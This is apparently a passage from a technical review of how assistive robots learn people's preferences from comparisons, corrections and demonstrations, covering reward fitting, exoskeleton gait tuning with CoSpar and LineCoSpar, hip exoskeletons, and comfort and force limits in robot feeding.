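|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 N | 0.2 m/s | −2.0 − 0.8 = −2.8 |
| B | 15 N | 0.1 m/s | −3.0 − 0.4 = −3.4 |

The difference is 0.6, so the model expects the patient to prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.65.

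To fit the weights, the computer minimises the cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice the person made:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the patient picks A, this comparison adds 0.44 to the loss. If she picks B, it adds 1.04, because the model gave B only about 35 per cent. The computer then changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

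$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})\bigr)\,\bigl(\phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, here 0.01. Stroke A had 5 newtons less force and 0.1 metres per second more speed than stroke B. If the patient picks A, the weight on force moves from −0.2 to about −0.218, and the weight on speed moves up very slightly from −4. If she picks B, the weight on force moves to about −0.168. This change is larger because the model gave B a lower probability than A.

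Larger weights describe a person who chooses more consistently. If both weights double, the difference becomes 1.2 and the probability rises to 0.77. For somebody who always picks the lighter stroke, larger weights keep improving the fit, so the search never settles on final values. Engineers prevent this by capping the weights or penalizing large ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, limits the length of the weight vector to 1.

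The same formula works if $\hat{r}$ is a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Exoskeleton researchers often use Gaussian processes, which assume little except that similar settings feel similar to the wearer.

### The missing zero point

Adding 100 to both scores in the table gives stroke A 97.2 and stroke B 96.6, but the difference is still 0.6 and the probability is still 0.65. Any constant cancels, so no number of comparisons can determine it. Comparisons can therefore rank behaviours without establishing that any of them is safe enough. For example, at the same two speeds but with forces of 100 and 105 newtons, the scores are −20.8 and −21.4, and the model again gives a probability of 0.65 that the patient will prefer the first stroke.

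An algorithm can wrongly treat a preference between two actions as approval of the chosen one. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot learns about harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase, from several kinds of question. In one kind, the person picks the safer of two actions. If both are unsafe, the person picks at random, and the algorithm still labels the chosen action acceptable. Another kind avoids this mistake by having the person say whether they approve of an action and, if not, whether the side effect is mild or severe.

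A person who stops the robot also gives evidence of how its movement compares with staying still. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Someone who hits the off switch could have done nothing, so the robot can compare the trajectory it was about to finish with freezing where it is, and infer that freezing is probably better. A patient's preference for one stroke over another doesn't show whether either stroke is better than no further movement.

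During contact, freezing is a poor alternative to compare with continuing. If the robot is already pressing a sponge too hard against someone, it will keep pressing when it freezes. The comparison would then teach the robot that steady pressure is fine and that the movement was the problem. For a robot that touches people, continuing should be compared with releasing contact.

*CALM* (2026) measured comfort directly by having 41 people stop a robot arm as it approached them. The stopping point marks how close a person will let the arm come, a boundary that comparisons cannot provide. Because this boundary reflects only what the person accepts, a limit on harm has to come from another source.

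### A push on the arm

When a patient pushes the robot's arm away from her elbow, she moves it at one moment, but the reward applies to whole trajectories. The robot needs a guess at the stroke she would have liked. Jeon and colleagues describe the standard way to get one, which is to spread the push smoothly over the moments before and after it, while the start and end of the motion stay put:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + A^{-1}\,\Delta$$

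$\xi_R$ is the robot's planned trajectory and $\xi_H$ is the deformed one. The vector $\Delta$ contains the displacement at the moment of the push and terms that fix the two ends. The matrix $A$ links neighbouring moments, so its inverse spreads an abrupt displacement into a smooth, gradual one.

The robot then treats $\xi_H$ as better than $\xi_R$ and changes the weights accordingly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use a simple rule. Written for a reward, it is

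$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a trajectory. This is almost the update for comparisons, without the factor that makes surprising answers count for more. If the push lowers the force of a stroke from 15 to 12 newtons and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight on force moves from −0.2 to −0.23.

Suppose the same push also slows the arm by 0.05 metres per second. The weight on speed then moves only from −4 to −4.0005, because speeds in metres per second are small numbers. This rule makes sense only if the features share a common scale, and Bobu and colleagues scale theirs to between 0 and 1. They also change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, because earlier experiments found that people correct one feature at a time more easily. If the patient meant to slow the arm but reduced the force by accident, the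 robot still learns the wrong preference.

The timing of a person's correction may also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses it to infer the person's goal.

### One reward model from three kinds of evidence

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) fit one reward model to three kinds of feedback from a person teaching a robot arm. The person can guide the arm by hand through the whole task (a demonstration), push it during part of the task (a correction), or rank motions after watching them (a preference). The reward model is a neural network that scores each state of the robot and its surroundings without needing predefined features. A trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its states.

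A preference comes with a loser, but a demonstration has nothing to compete against. The algorithm therefore makes competitors by bending the person's trajectory $\xi$ at random:

$$\hat{\xi} = \xi + M\lambda, \qquad M = (A^\top A)^{-1}$$

The vector $\lambda$ contains a random number for every time step. Adding these numbers directly to the path would make the arm jitter, and a network could learn to prefer the human's version just because it is smooth. The matrix $A$ here computes accelerations, and multiplying $\lambda$ by $M$ spreads the effect of each random number over neighbouring time steps. This produces smooth variations that stay near the original path.

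Next, the algorithm turns each kind of evidence into Bradley-Terry comparisons:

- A demonstration should beat its own random deformations.
- A correction should beat the piece of the robot's motion that it replaced, and also its own deformations.
- A preferred motion should beat only the motions ranked below it, because the person may have disliked them all.

For corrections, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum \Bigl[\log P(\xi_c \succ \xi_r) + \mathbb{E}\,\log P(\xi_c \succ \hat{\xi}_c)\Bigr]$$

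where $\xi_c$ is the corrected piece, $\xi_r$ is the robot's original piece, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the deformations. The total loss adds the corresponding terms for demonstrations and preferences. The algorithm trains three networks on it from different random starting points, retrains them after each new input, and averages their scores.

Finally, the robot uses an optimiser to find the highest-scoring trajectory, given the arm's starting position and, if known, the goal. This means it doesn't have to learn by trial and error beside a person. In simulation, the robot learned better from two inputs of each kind than from six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

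In the user study, 15 people from a university campus taught a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup low over a table, five to reach a goal while keeping away from the person teaching it, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each participant used Mehta and Losey's method and three rival algorithms in varying order, giving each one six inputs. Mehta and Losey measured regret, which is how far the learned motion fell short of the best possible motion under the task's true reward. Their method had lower regret than all three rivals on the keep-away task and lower regret than two of the three on the other tasks. Participants rated it the best learner and preferred it to two of the rivals for future use, but didn't find it reliably easier to teach.

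Only five people taught each task, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the learning method from that of the evidence it received. The new method received all three kinds of evidence, while its rivals received either six demonstrations or two demonstrations and four preferences. It also took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for the two rivals that people liked less. The researchers set the tasks, and the survey did not cover comfort or safety. The study therefore shows that a few physical inputs can teach an arm a task that somebody has in mind, but it does not establish whether such inputs can teach the arm how a person wants to be touched.

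The method also assumes that the person's trajectory is better than any deformed version of it, which looks risky in care. The deformations bend the trajectory in every direction, including further the way the person was pushing. If a patient with weak arms moves the sponge two centimetres but wanted it ten centimetres away, the network learns that two is better than three. Mehta and Losey recognise the general problem, giving the example of a teacher who can't reach across a table. They suggest that rankings could correct for it, since the same person can still judge a motion that goes all the way. They also state that they cannot guarantee the robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people unless designers impose limits, for example on speed or workspace.

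### What the features leave out

Suppose the sponge tilts and the edge of its holder digs into the skin. A force of 10 newtons over 10 square centimetres is a pressure of 10 kilopascals. The same force over one square centimetre is 100 kilopascals, which hurts. The example reward includes only force and speed, so it gives both strokes the same score. The patient picks the flat sponge every time, but the model keeps predicting a 50 per cent chance of that choice. Because the features omit contact area, $\phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})$ is zero, so the update is zero and the model cannot learn that the edge hurts.

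If the tilted strokes are also faster, the outcome is worse, because the fit lowers the weight on speed instead. The robot slows down but keeps using the edge. Mehta and Losey found a similar problem with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons about a task with three relevant features. A method using predefined features outperformed their network when it had all three. When one was missing, the method got worse with more answers because it treated them as evidence about the other two. The network did better in that case because it worked from the raw state. But a network can't recover contact area either if nothing in the state depends on it.

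Bobu and colleagues try to detect the gap and fill it. Their robot estimates a number $\beta$ that measures how well any setting of the known weights explains a push:

$$P(\xi_H \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{\beta\,\hat{r}_w(\xi_H)}$$

If $\beta$ is high, the known features explain the push, and the robot changes their weights. If $\beta$ is near zero, the push looks random, and the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person does this by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop to well clear of it. Each state on this path should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a path of 39 states, the average in the robot experiments, yields 741 comparisons. A network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

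Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested this with 12 people who dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Ten paths per feature produced features far better than random ones and not reliably worse than an expert's. Nearly all the participants were men, and all had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them what to teach, whereas a patient would have to work out for herself that the edge was the problem. Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing feature, such as comfort, can be too abstract to teach. Touch poses another difficulty because the path has to start where the feature is strongest, so a patient teaching the robot that edges hurt would begin with the edge digging into her arm.

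Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, avoid the risk of damage by collecting corrections on a virtual robot arm in extended reality. They also let the teacher correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot repeats the same motion while the teacher moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

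They tested this with a laptop, which the robot should avoid, and a cup beside it that didn't matter. None of their models could identify the relevant object from corrections to the arm. With corrections to the scene, one model learned to avoid the laptop, while the others either avoided too wide an area or failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. The equivalent for a bathing robot might be to replay one stroke on a virtual arm and swap the hard-edged holder for a soft one.

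Sometimes the feature is available but doesn't vary in the data. If every washing demonstration runs at the same speed, the robot cannot learn from them whether the person cares about speed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot look for such gaps, describe them in words and request demonstrations that fill them. *Asking Smarter Questions* instead chooses comparisons that target the unresolved features.

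### Choosing the next question

Patients will answer only so many questions, so it pays to choose them well. Mehta and Losey use the disagreement between their three networks. If $p_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to stroke A beating stroke B, the expected information from asking is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H(p_k)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the three probabilities and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no answer in bits. If all three networks give 0.5, the strokes are probably about equally good and the question is worth 0 bits. If two networks give 0.9 and the third gives 0.1, each is confident but they contradict each other, and the answer is worth about 0.48 bits. Questions chosen this way taught the robot faster than random ones in the simulation with 500 people.

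Selecting comparisons carefully can greatly reduce the number a robot needs, but still leave too many for a person to answer. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed 958 random comparisons to bring its error in predicting preferences down to 10 per cent. Selecting the most informative comparisons cut this to 563, and selecting them by how the answers were predicted to move the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes cut it to 413. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method that designs both the robot's motions and the settings in which it shows them, people answered six comparisons per task. The instructions defined the correct preferences, so participants didn't have to work out their own.

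A robot can also choose what kind of feedback to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. Anand and Saisubramanian also consider how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how likely the person is to provide it. Their simulated people are always accurate when they answer, which can't be expected of a tired patient.

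These methods don't account for the physical risk of asking a question. A bathing robot has to perform both strokes on the patient before she can compare them, and the networks are likely to disagree most about strokes unlike any she has felt, including very firm ones. The robot should therefore only ask about strokes within a fixed force limit, even if it would learn more from a firmer stroke.

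## Learning a wearer's preferred walking pattern in an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person straps on and walks in. It pushes on the body throughout every step, so the wearer directly feels any change in its settings and is well placed to judge it. Several of the studies below used Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton made by Wandercraft. Its 12 motorised joints move the legs of people who cannot move them on their own.

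Engineers can compute gaits that keep the Atalante exoskeleton upright, but they don't know which ones will feel comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) use the wearer's feedback to find out. They first compute a library of gaits, each required to repeat stably from one step to the next. Their algorithm, CoSpar, then searches the library for the gait the wearer likes best. Because CoSpar searches only the library, the wearer's feedback cannot lead it to a gait that fails the stability requirement.

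The wearer has to walk again for each comparison. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, list session length, fatigue, adaptation and safety as limits on how much data one person can supply. Tucker and colleagues found that wearers also had trouble remembering more than two trials at once, so CoSpar has them compare each gait only with the one before. This yields about 30 answers in an hour.

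### Fitting a Gaussian process to comparisons

With so few answers, the model has to extrapolate from the gaits a person has tried to the ones they haven't. A Gaussian process does this by giving an estimate and its uncertainty at every setting. It starts from the assumption that similar settings feel similar, expressed as a covariance between the scores of any two settings $x$ and $x'$:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

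Here $s^2$ is how much scores vary overall, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between scores falls with distance. With a length scale of 3 centimetres, the scores of two step lengths 1 centimetre apart have a correlation of 0.95 before any data are collected. At 3 centimetres apart the correlation is 0.61, and at 10 centimetres it is practically zero. If a wearer likes 12-centimetre steps, the model therefore raises its estimate a lot for 13 centimetres and very little for 18 centimetres.

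To fit the scores $\mathbf{f}$ of all the settings, the computer minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f} \;-\; \sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \mathbf{f})$$

where $K$ is the table of covariances. The second term is the usual loss for comparisons. The first penalises scores that stray far from zero or jump between neighbouring settings, which also keeps them from growing without limit.

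The scores at the minimum are the estimates, and the curvature there measures their uncertainty. The more a small change in a score worsens the fit, the more certain that score is. This method is called the Laplace approximation. It replaces the true distribution of possible scores with a bell curve that has the same height and curvature at the peak.

Comparisons still leave the scores without a meaningful zero, so a wearer may dislike even the highest-scoring gait.

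### CoSpar, one trial at a time

CoSpar repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one complete set of scores at random from the current Gaussian process.
2. Find the gait with the highest score in that draw, and let the person walk with it for as long as they need to form an opinion.
3. Ask, "Did you like this trial more or less than the last trial?" The wearer can also answer "no preference", which adds no data.
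4. Ask whether the wearer would change anything. If they have just walked with 12-centimetre steps and want slightly longer ones, record that 13 centimetres beats 12.
5. Refit the Gaussian process and start again.

The random draw in the first step, known as Thompson sampling, controls how widely the search explores. Early on, most scores are uncertain, so almost any gait can score highest in a draw. Later, the draws resemble each other and the search narrows to a small region.

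The suggestions in the fourth step provide extra data without extra walking, but they concern gaits the wearer may never have felt. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) present *POLAR*, a software toolbox that combines CoSpar with its successors. They give the example of someone who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They advise engineers to assume more noise in suggestions than in comparisons, and more still in ratings on a scale.

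Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar on Atalante. The algorithm chose among 15 step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres, and each person completed 20 trials. After five trials, it had narrowed the search to a small range. At the end, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest model scores, in random order and without knowing which was which. They then ranked the three gaits, and all three people's rankings matched the model's. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 216, so the model had clearly learned something about their preferences. But the three gaits had widely separated scores, so the test can't show whether the top gait was better than similar gaits.

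One of the three people then repeated the procedure with two parameters at a time, first step length and step duration, then step length and step width. The blind rankings again matched the model.

### LineCoSpar and six gait parameters

CoSpar keeps a score for every gait in the library, and the number of gaits grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values for each of six parameters, the library would hold a million gaits, and the table of covariances would have a million rows and a million columns. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that CoSpar's updates were inconveniently slow with four parameters and infeasible with five or more.

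Their alternative, LineCoSpar, considers only a small set of gaits at a time. Before each trial, it draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated score. A step along this line usually changes all six parameters at once, for example making the steps a little longer, slower and narrower. The algorithm then fits the Gaussian process to evenly spaced points on the line, plus every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten points on the line, the set contains at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial. The algorithm chooses the next gait from this set by Thompson sampling, as before. Because every line passes through the gait with the highest current score, the search keeps returning to gaits the wearer is likely to accept.

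Simulations with randomly generated preferences suggested that about 20 trials would be enough. However, the paper's formula, as printed, makes each of these preferences linear, so the best gait always lies at the edge of the allowed range. It would be harder to find the best gait for someone who likes medium steps.

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton then tried LineCoSpar on Atalante. After an hour of setup, each person did 30 trials in about an hour. The parameters were step length, step duration, step width, step height, and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis. Without telling the participants, the researchers then switched to validation trials, in which each person compared the gait the model scored highest with four random ones.

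Participants preferred the model's gait in 20 of 24 comparisons with random gaits, when about 12 would be expected by chance. Four people preferred it all four times and one preferred it three times, but subject 4 preferred it only once. Random gaits are a weak baseline, though, and subject 4's result shows that after an hour of answering questions, someone can still end up with a gait they like less than most of the alternatives.

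The chosen gaits varied widely. Subject 1, the tallest at 1.85 metres, got steps of 8.4 centimetres, close to the minimum. Subject 6, who was 19 centimetres shorter, got steps of 17.7 centimetres, close to the maximum. A formula that scaled step length with height would have given both of them the wrong step length.

All participants in both studies could walk unaided, unlike the people Atalante is designed for. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Someone without feeling in their legs would have to judge a gait mainly by balance and upper-body motion, and might not notice a strap that presses too hard.

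### Two kinds of stability

If one physical quantity explained these preferences, engineers could optimise it directly without running trials on people. Tucker and colleagues tested whether one did, using the comparisons from LineCoSpar's validation trials. They modelled the wearer and exoskeleton as an inverted pendulum, a single mass balanced on a massless leg.

One candidate was a static cost, the squared distance between the centre of mass and the centre of pressure, the point on the ground where the foot's push is centred. Keeping this distance small keeps the body over the supporting foot, so the walker could stop mid-step without toppling. The dynamic cost was the squared distance between the swinging foot and the place where it should land. A gait can have a low dynamic cost even when the body tips forward and the next step catches it.

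A third cost combined the foot-placement term with terms for the position and speed of the body and the movement of the centre of pressure. The researchers fitted its weights to the participants' choices, once with everybody's data and once for each person using only the other five people's data. The table shows the percentage of each participant's preferences that each cost predicted correctly, where a cost unrelated to those preferences would score about 50.

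| Cost | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 | Subject 5 | Subject 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Dynamic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Combined, fitted to everyone | 75 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Combined, fitted to the other five | 75 | 100 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Subjects 1 and 5 had opposite preferences. The dynamic cost predicted all of subject 1's choices but got nearly all of subject 5's wrong. The static cost predicted all of subject 5's choices but did no better than chance on subject 1's. The combined cost fitted to the other five people also predicted subject 5's choices very poorly. A manufacturer who tuned one gait on a group like this would give subject 5 nearly the opposite of what they preferred.

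In Tucker and colleagues' results, the dynamic cost did no better than chance for subject 3 and worse than the static cost for subject 6. They nevertheless describe subject 5 as the only outlier and say the dynamic cost captured the other five people's preferences. The percentages differ in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests about eight comparisons per person, so one different answer would change a percentage noticeably. The difference between subjects 1 and 5 is large enough to take seriously, but there are too few data to classify the other four.

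Every gait in the library had already passed the same stability test, so these results don't mean that subject 1 preferred a gait that was more likely to cause a fall. The two costs describe styles of walking among these gaits, and a person may like one style because it feels secure or because it feels natural.

To study such differences, researchers need to know how much a person likes many gaits, and an algorithm that concentrates on the favourite tells them little about the rest. POLAR therefore offers a second way to choose trials, which picks the gait whose answer should be most informative about the whole range. To avoid putting people through gaits they hate, it skips any setting where

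$$\text{estimate} + \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}$$

falls below a threshold. Whoever runs the toolbox chooses this threshold, to separate the rating categories worth exploring from the ones to avoid. With a large λ, an untried gait passes because its uncertainty is high. The rule spares people gaits that resemble ones they disliked, but it can't protect anyone from the first bad one.

### Hip exoskeletons in 2025 and 2026

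Recent studies have used lighter devices that help people who are already walking. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people walk on a treadmill in eWalk, a 5-kilogram device that pushes and pulls on the thighs. Its assistance had six settings: the peak torque, the time of the peak and the time taken to reach it, each set separately for the leg's backward and forward swing. The researchers kept peak torque between 5 and 8 newton metres to avoid uncomfortable settings.

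Each participant made 12 comparisons. For each one, they walked for 20 seconds with one setting, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another setting, then said which they preferred. The walking took nine minutes in total, not counting the pauses for answers.

Learning was this fast partly because the reward model is a weighted sum of the six numbers rather than a Gaussian process. A weighted sum needs little data, but it always gives the highest score to one end of each number's range. For all eight participants, the backward push ended up peaking near the earliest time allowed. They may really have wanted early assistance, which Ramella and colleagues note benefited users in other studies, or the model may have exaggerated a mild preference.

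The participants then compared their preferred setting with altered versions of it. Most stuck with their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the researchers changed how quickly the torque rose. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people care less about the rise than about the timing and size of the peak. Twelve comparisons may also have been too few to learn what these four wanted.

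Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, returned to the Gaussian process. Their hip exoskeleton weighs 3.8 kilograms, and six numbers fix three points on its torque curve. In each of 20 rounds, the wearer compares two settings that the algorithm picks by maximising

$$m(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,c(x)$$

where $m$ is the estimated score, $c$ is its uncertainty, and β sets how much uncertainty counts in a setting's favour. Suppose setting A has an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and setting B has 0.3 and 0.4. With $\sqrt{\beta}$ at 1, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6 because it might turn out to be excellent. With $\sqrt{\beta}$ at 0.2, A wins by 0.52 to 0.38. The algorithm uses a larger β for one setting in each pair and a smaller one for the other, so the wearer compares a gamble with a safer bet. It also draws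 most of its candidates from around the settings that have scored well so far, and keeps all of them within bounds that the researchers set beforehand.

Five healthy people already familiar with the device completed this procedure at three walking speeds. A session took about 21 minutes, including validation. Participants preferred the optimised setting to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time, and most of the exceptions occurred when the two torque curves were similar. The number of validation comparisons is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report five in one place and two in another.

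Repeating the whole procedure for three walking speeds triples the work. To reduce this, Baek and colleagues use a Gaussian process that treats speed or load as another input, so that an answer given at one speed also counts, to a lesser degree, at nearby speeds. They tested it on existing data from nine healthy adults who wore ankle or elbow exoskeletons. With only five settings tried per condition, sharing answers across conditions raised the correlation with each person's reference scores from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. The reference scores came from models fitted to all the data, so the gain shows only that sharing brings the estimates closer to what a longer session would have found. In simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions.

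### Preference and effort

Engineers often tune exoskeletons to minimise metabolic cost, the energy the wearer's body uses, which they estimate from breathing. Whether preference tracks metabolic cost seems to depend on whether the wearer or the exoskeleton does the walking. In the CoSpar experiments, Tucker and colleagues recorded metabolic cost and found it uninformative about preference. Atalante moves the legs without any effort from the wearer, so one gait can be more pleasant than another without saving the wearer energy.

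The wearer of a hip exoskeleton still does most of the work, and saving effort could be a large part of what people like. At their preferred settings, participants in Liu and colleagues' study used 14.5 to 15.4 per cent less energy than when they wore the device switched off. Part of that saving only makes up for the burden of wearing the device, and compared with walking without it, they saved 8.6 to 13.0 per cent. Only two or three people took part in these measurements.

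These figures show that a preferred setting can save energy, but not that people prefer the setting that saves the most. More relevant evidence comes from two participants who also walked with random settings. Their peak muscle activity was 19.0 and 22.8 per cent higher, at the two speeds tested, than with the optimised settings, so the settings they preferred at least made their muscles work less than random ones did. Liu and colleagues did not test how closely preference matches the lowest energy use, which would require searching for each person's lowest-energy setting separately and having that person compare it blind with the preferred one.

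Ramella and colleagues measured power at the device instead. When the motor pushes in the direction the thigh is moving, it adds power to the walk, and when it pushes the other way, it works against the wearer. The settings people chose had a lower ratio of opposing to helpful power than the ones they rejected. Comfort in a hip exoskeleton may simply mean less opposing power, since a person can feel a motor working against their leg. The study did not measure how much energy the wearers used.

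### When the wearer adapts

All these models assume that a wearer has one fixed score for each setting, but people new to an exoskeleton are still learning to walk in it. Suppose a newcomer prefers 10-centimetre steps to 15-centimetre steps because long steps feel precarious, and half an hour later prefers the long ones. The two answers cancel out, so the model gives both step lengths the same score, and its uncertainty about the difference between them shrinks. Liu and colleagues enter "no preference" as one vote for each setting, so a wearer who has changed their mind looks the same in the model as one who doesn't care.

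The search can also influence what the wearer comes to like. CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate their later trials near the wearer's current favourite gait, so the wearer gets the most practice with similar gaits, which may then feel better because they are familiar. Validation against random gaits would not reveal this effect, because the wearer has had less practice with most of them.

Participants' prior experience with exoskeletons differed widely across the studies. The LineCoSpar participants had never worn one, Ramella and colleagues gave theirs ten minutes of practice with a standard setting, and Liu and colleagues recruited people who knew the device from earlier experiments. None of the studies retested participants days or weeks later to see whether their preferences had lasted. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge in the LineCoSpar study that preferences may change over time and leave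 the problem to future work.

The existing models could accommodate some change. CoSpar allows a separate noise level for each comparison, so an engineer could make older answers count for less by assigning them more noise. Baek and colleagues' method could treat hours of experience as another condition, like walking speed. They have already used it for one bodily change, by varying how much fatiguing exercise people did in their elbow experiment. Either approach would need data from several days, and the later sessions should include gaits that the wearer disliked at first, with enough time to practise them before judging them again.

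## Learning how much contact a person accepts in feeding and bathing

Someone who dislikes an exoskeleton's gait can reject it after a few steps, but a robot that feeds or washes a person has to bring a fork or a heavy arm up to the body before that person can judge the contact. Designers can specify in advance how much contact they think people will accept, or the robot can learn this from what people say while it works.

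### A handwritten cost for the space near the face

*Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) uses one cost function for discomfort and another for inefficiency to choose the path a robot takes to bring food to a person's mouth. If a baby carrot is skewered crosswise on the fork, for example, many paths avoid collisions, but some pass close to the eyes and others deliver only the tip of the carrot.

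The discomfort cost assumes that people want the robot to stay inside a cone that starts at the mouth and widens away from the face. For a single point on the robot, fork or food, the cost is

$$J = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{x^\top \Sigma\, x}{z^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the point's distance in front of the mouth, and $x$ is its distance from the line running straight out of the mouth. The weights in $\Sigma$ make the cost rise faster above the mouth than below it, because an arm above the mouth blocks the view. If all the weights are 1, a point 10 centimetres off the line has a cost of 0.63 when it is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, and 0.11 at 30 centimetres. The planner averages the cost over a grid of lines of sight from the mouth, so a bulky arm has a higher cost than a thin fork in the same place.

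The inefficiency cost is the cube root of the share of food left outside the mouth. It is 0.79 when half the carrot is left outside and 0.5 when an eighth is. The planner adds a weighted sum of the two costs to the path length.

Belkhale and colleagues took the cone from research on personal space and did not fit any part of their formula to ratings. They had also surveyed people with mobility impairments, one of whom wanted the arm to stay low and out of sight. In more than 500 simulated trajectories, a planner that strongly favoured comfort had an average discomfort cost of 0.62 and an inefficiency cost of 0.98. With the weights the researchers chose, inefficiency fell to 0.56 and discomfort rose only to 0.65, as measured by their own formula.

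In a test of the formula, the robot fed carrots in four orientations to six non-disabled people. It planned for comfort alone, efficiency alone or both, or used a fixed final pose. Participants ranked the combined method above each of the others and found it reliably more comfortable than the fixed pose. Planning for efficiency alone often scored worse on comfort than planning for comfort alone, as the formula predicts, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

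With six people, the study could have detected only a large difference. The wording of the question may also have hidden an effect. Participants rated the statement "I was able to comfortably take a bite", so a comfortable approach would still have scored lower if the carrot arrived at an awkward angle. People's movements support the cone more directly. They tended to pull back when the fork came from above, close to the face, and to lean in when it came from below.

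The formula does not account for touch. Belkhale and colleagues note that comfort also depends on forces on the mouth from badly angled food, jitter in the arm and small positioning errors. A separate controller overrode the planned path whenever the force on the fork exceeded about 0.25 newtons. They chose not to measure comfort by force, because an ordinary bite often pushes on the fork much harder than the slight contacts that might bother someone.

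### Forces inside the mouth

A robot may need to respond differently to the same push at different moments in a bite. Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, built a robot whose fork gives way easily as it enters the mouth, so that the person can guide it. The robot treats a force above 0.3 newtons as a bite. After that, the fork still gives way sideways but holds firm along the line of exit, so that the person's teeth don't stop it from leaving. The robot aborts the motion if the force exceeds 3 newtons.

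Eleven able-bodied people ate foods ranging from blueberries to cheesecake from this robot, from three other robot methods and from a human feeder, and ranked all five. One of the other methods gave way more readily throughout the bite. Its median rank for safety was last for every category of food, although a designer might expect it to feel safest. In 6 of its 66 trials the person failed to take the bite, compared with 3 for the robot that changed its response. Shaikewitz and colleagues suspect that the more yielding method moved jerkily and startled people. For hard foods such as carrot, participants preferred a fork that gave way less, because they could pull the food off it more easily.

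A feeding robot also needs to respond differently to a bite and a muscle spasm, even if both produce the same force. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise four kinds of contact from a tenth of a second of camera and force data: a collision as the fork enters the mouth, the tongue moving the food to where the person can chew it, a spasm, and a bite. The robot yields to the tongue and to spasms, and withdraws after a bite.

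The researchers collected 3,072 examples from six people. The classifier scored 0.87 on a person it had not seen, using an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. In a later, less controlled experiment, the score fell to 0.72, and adding some of each participant's own data raised it only to 0.77.

In that later experiment, 14 people without mobility limitations imitated a care recipient who has spasms. One version of the robot kept moving toward its target during the spasm. It pressed significantly harder than the versions that yielded, and participants rated it uncomfortable. Another version withdrew at any contact, and participants found it the least satisfying. The researchers always gave the robot the correct type of contact, so these ratings don't include the discomfort that a misclassified spasm would cause.

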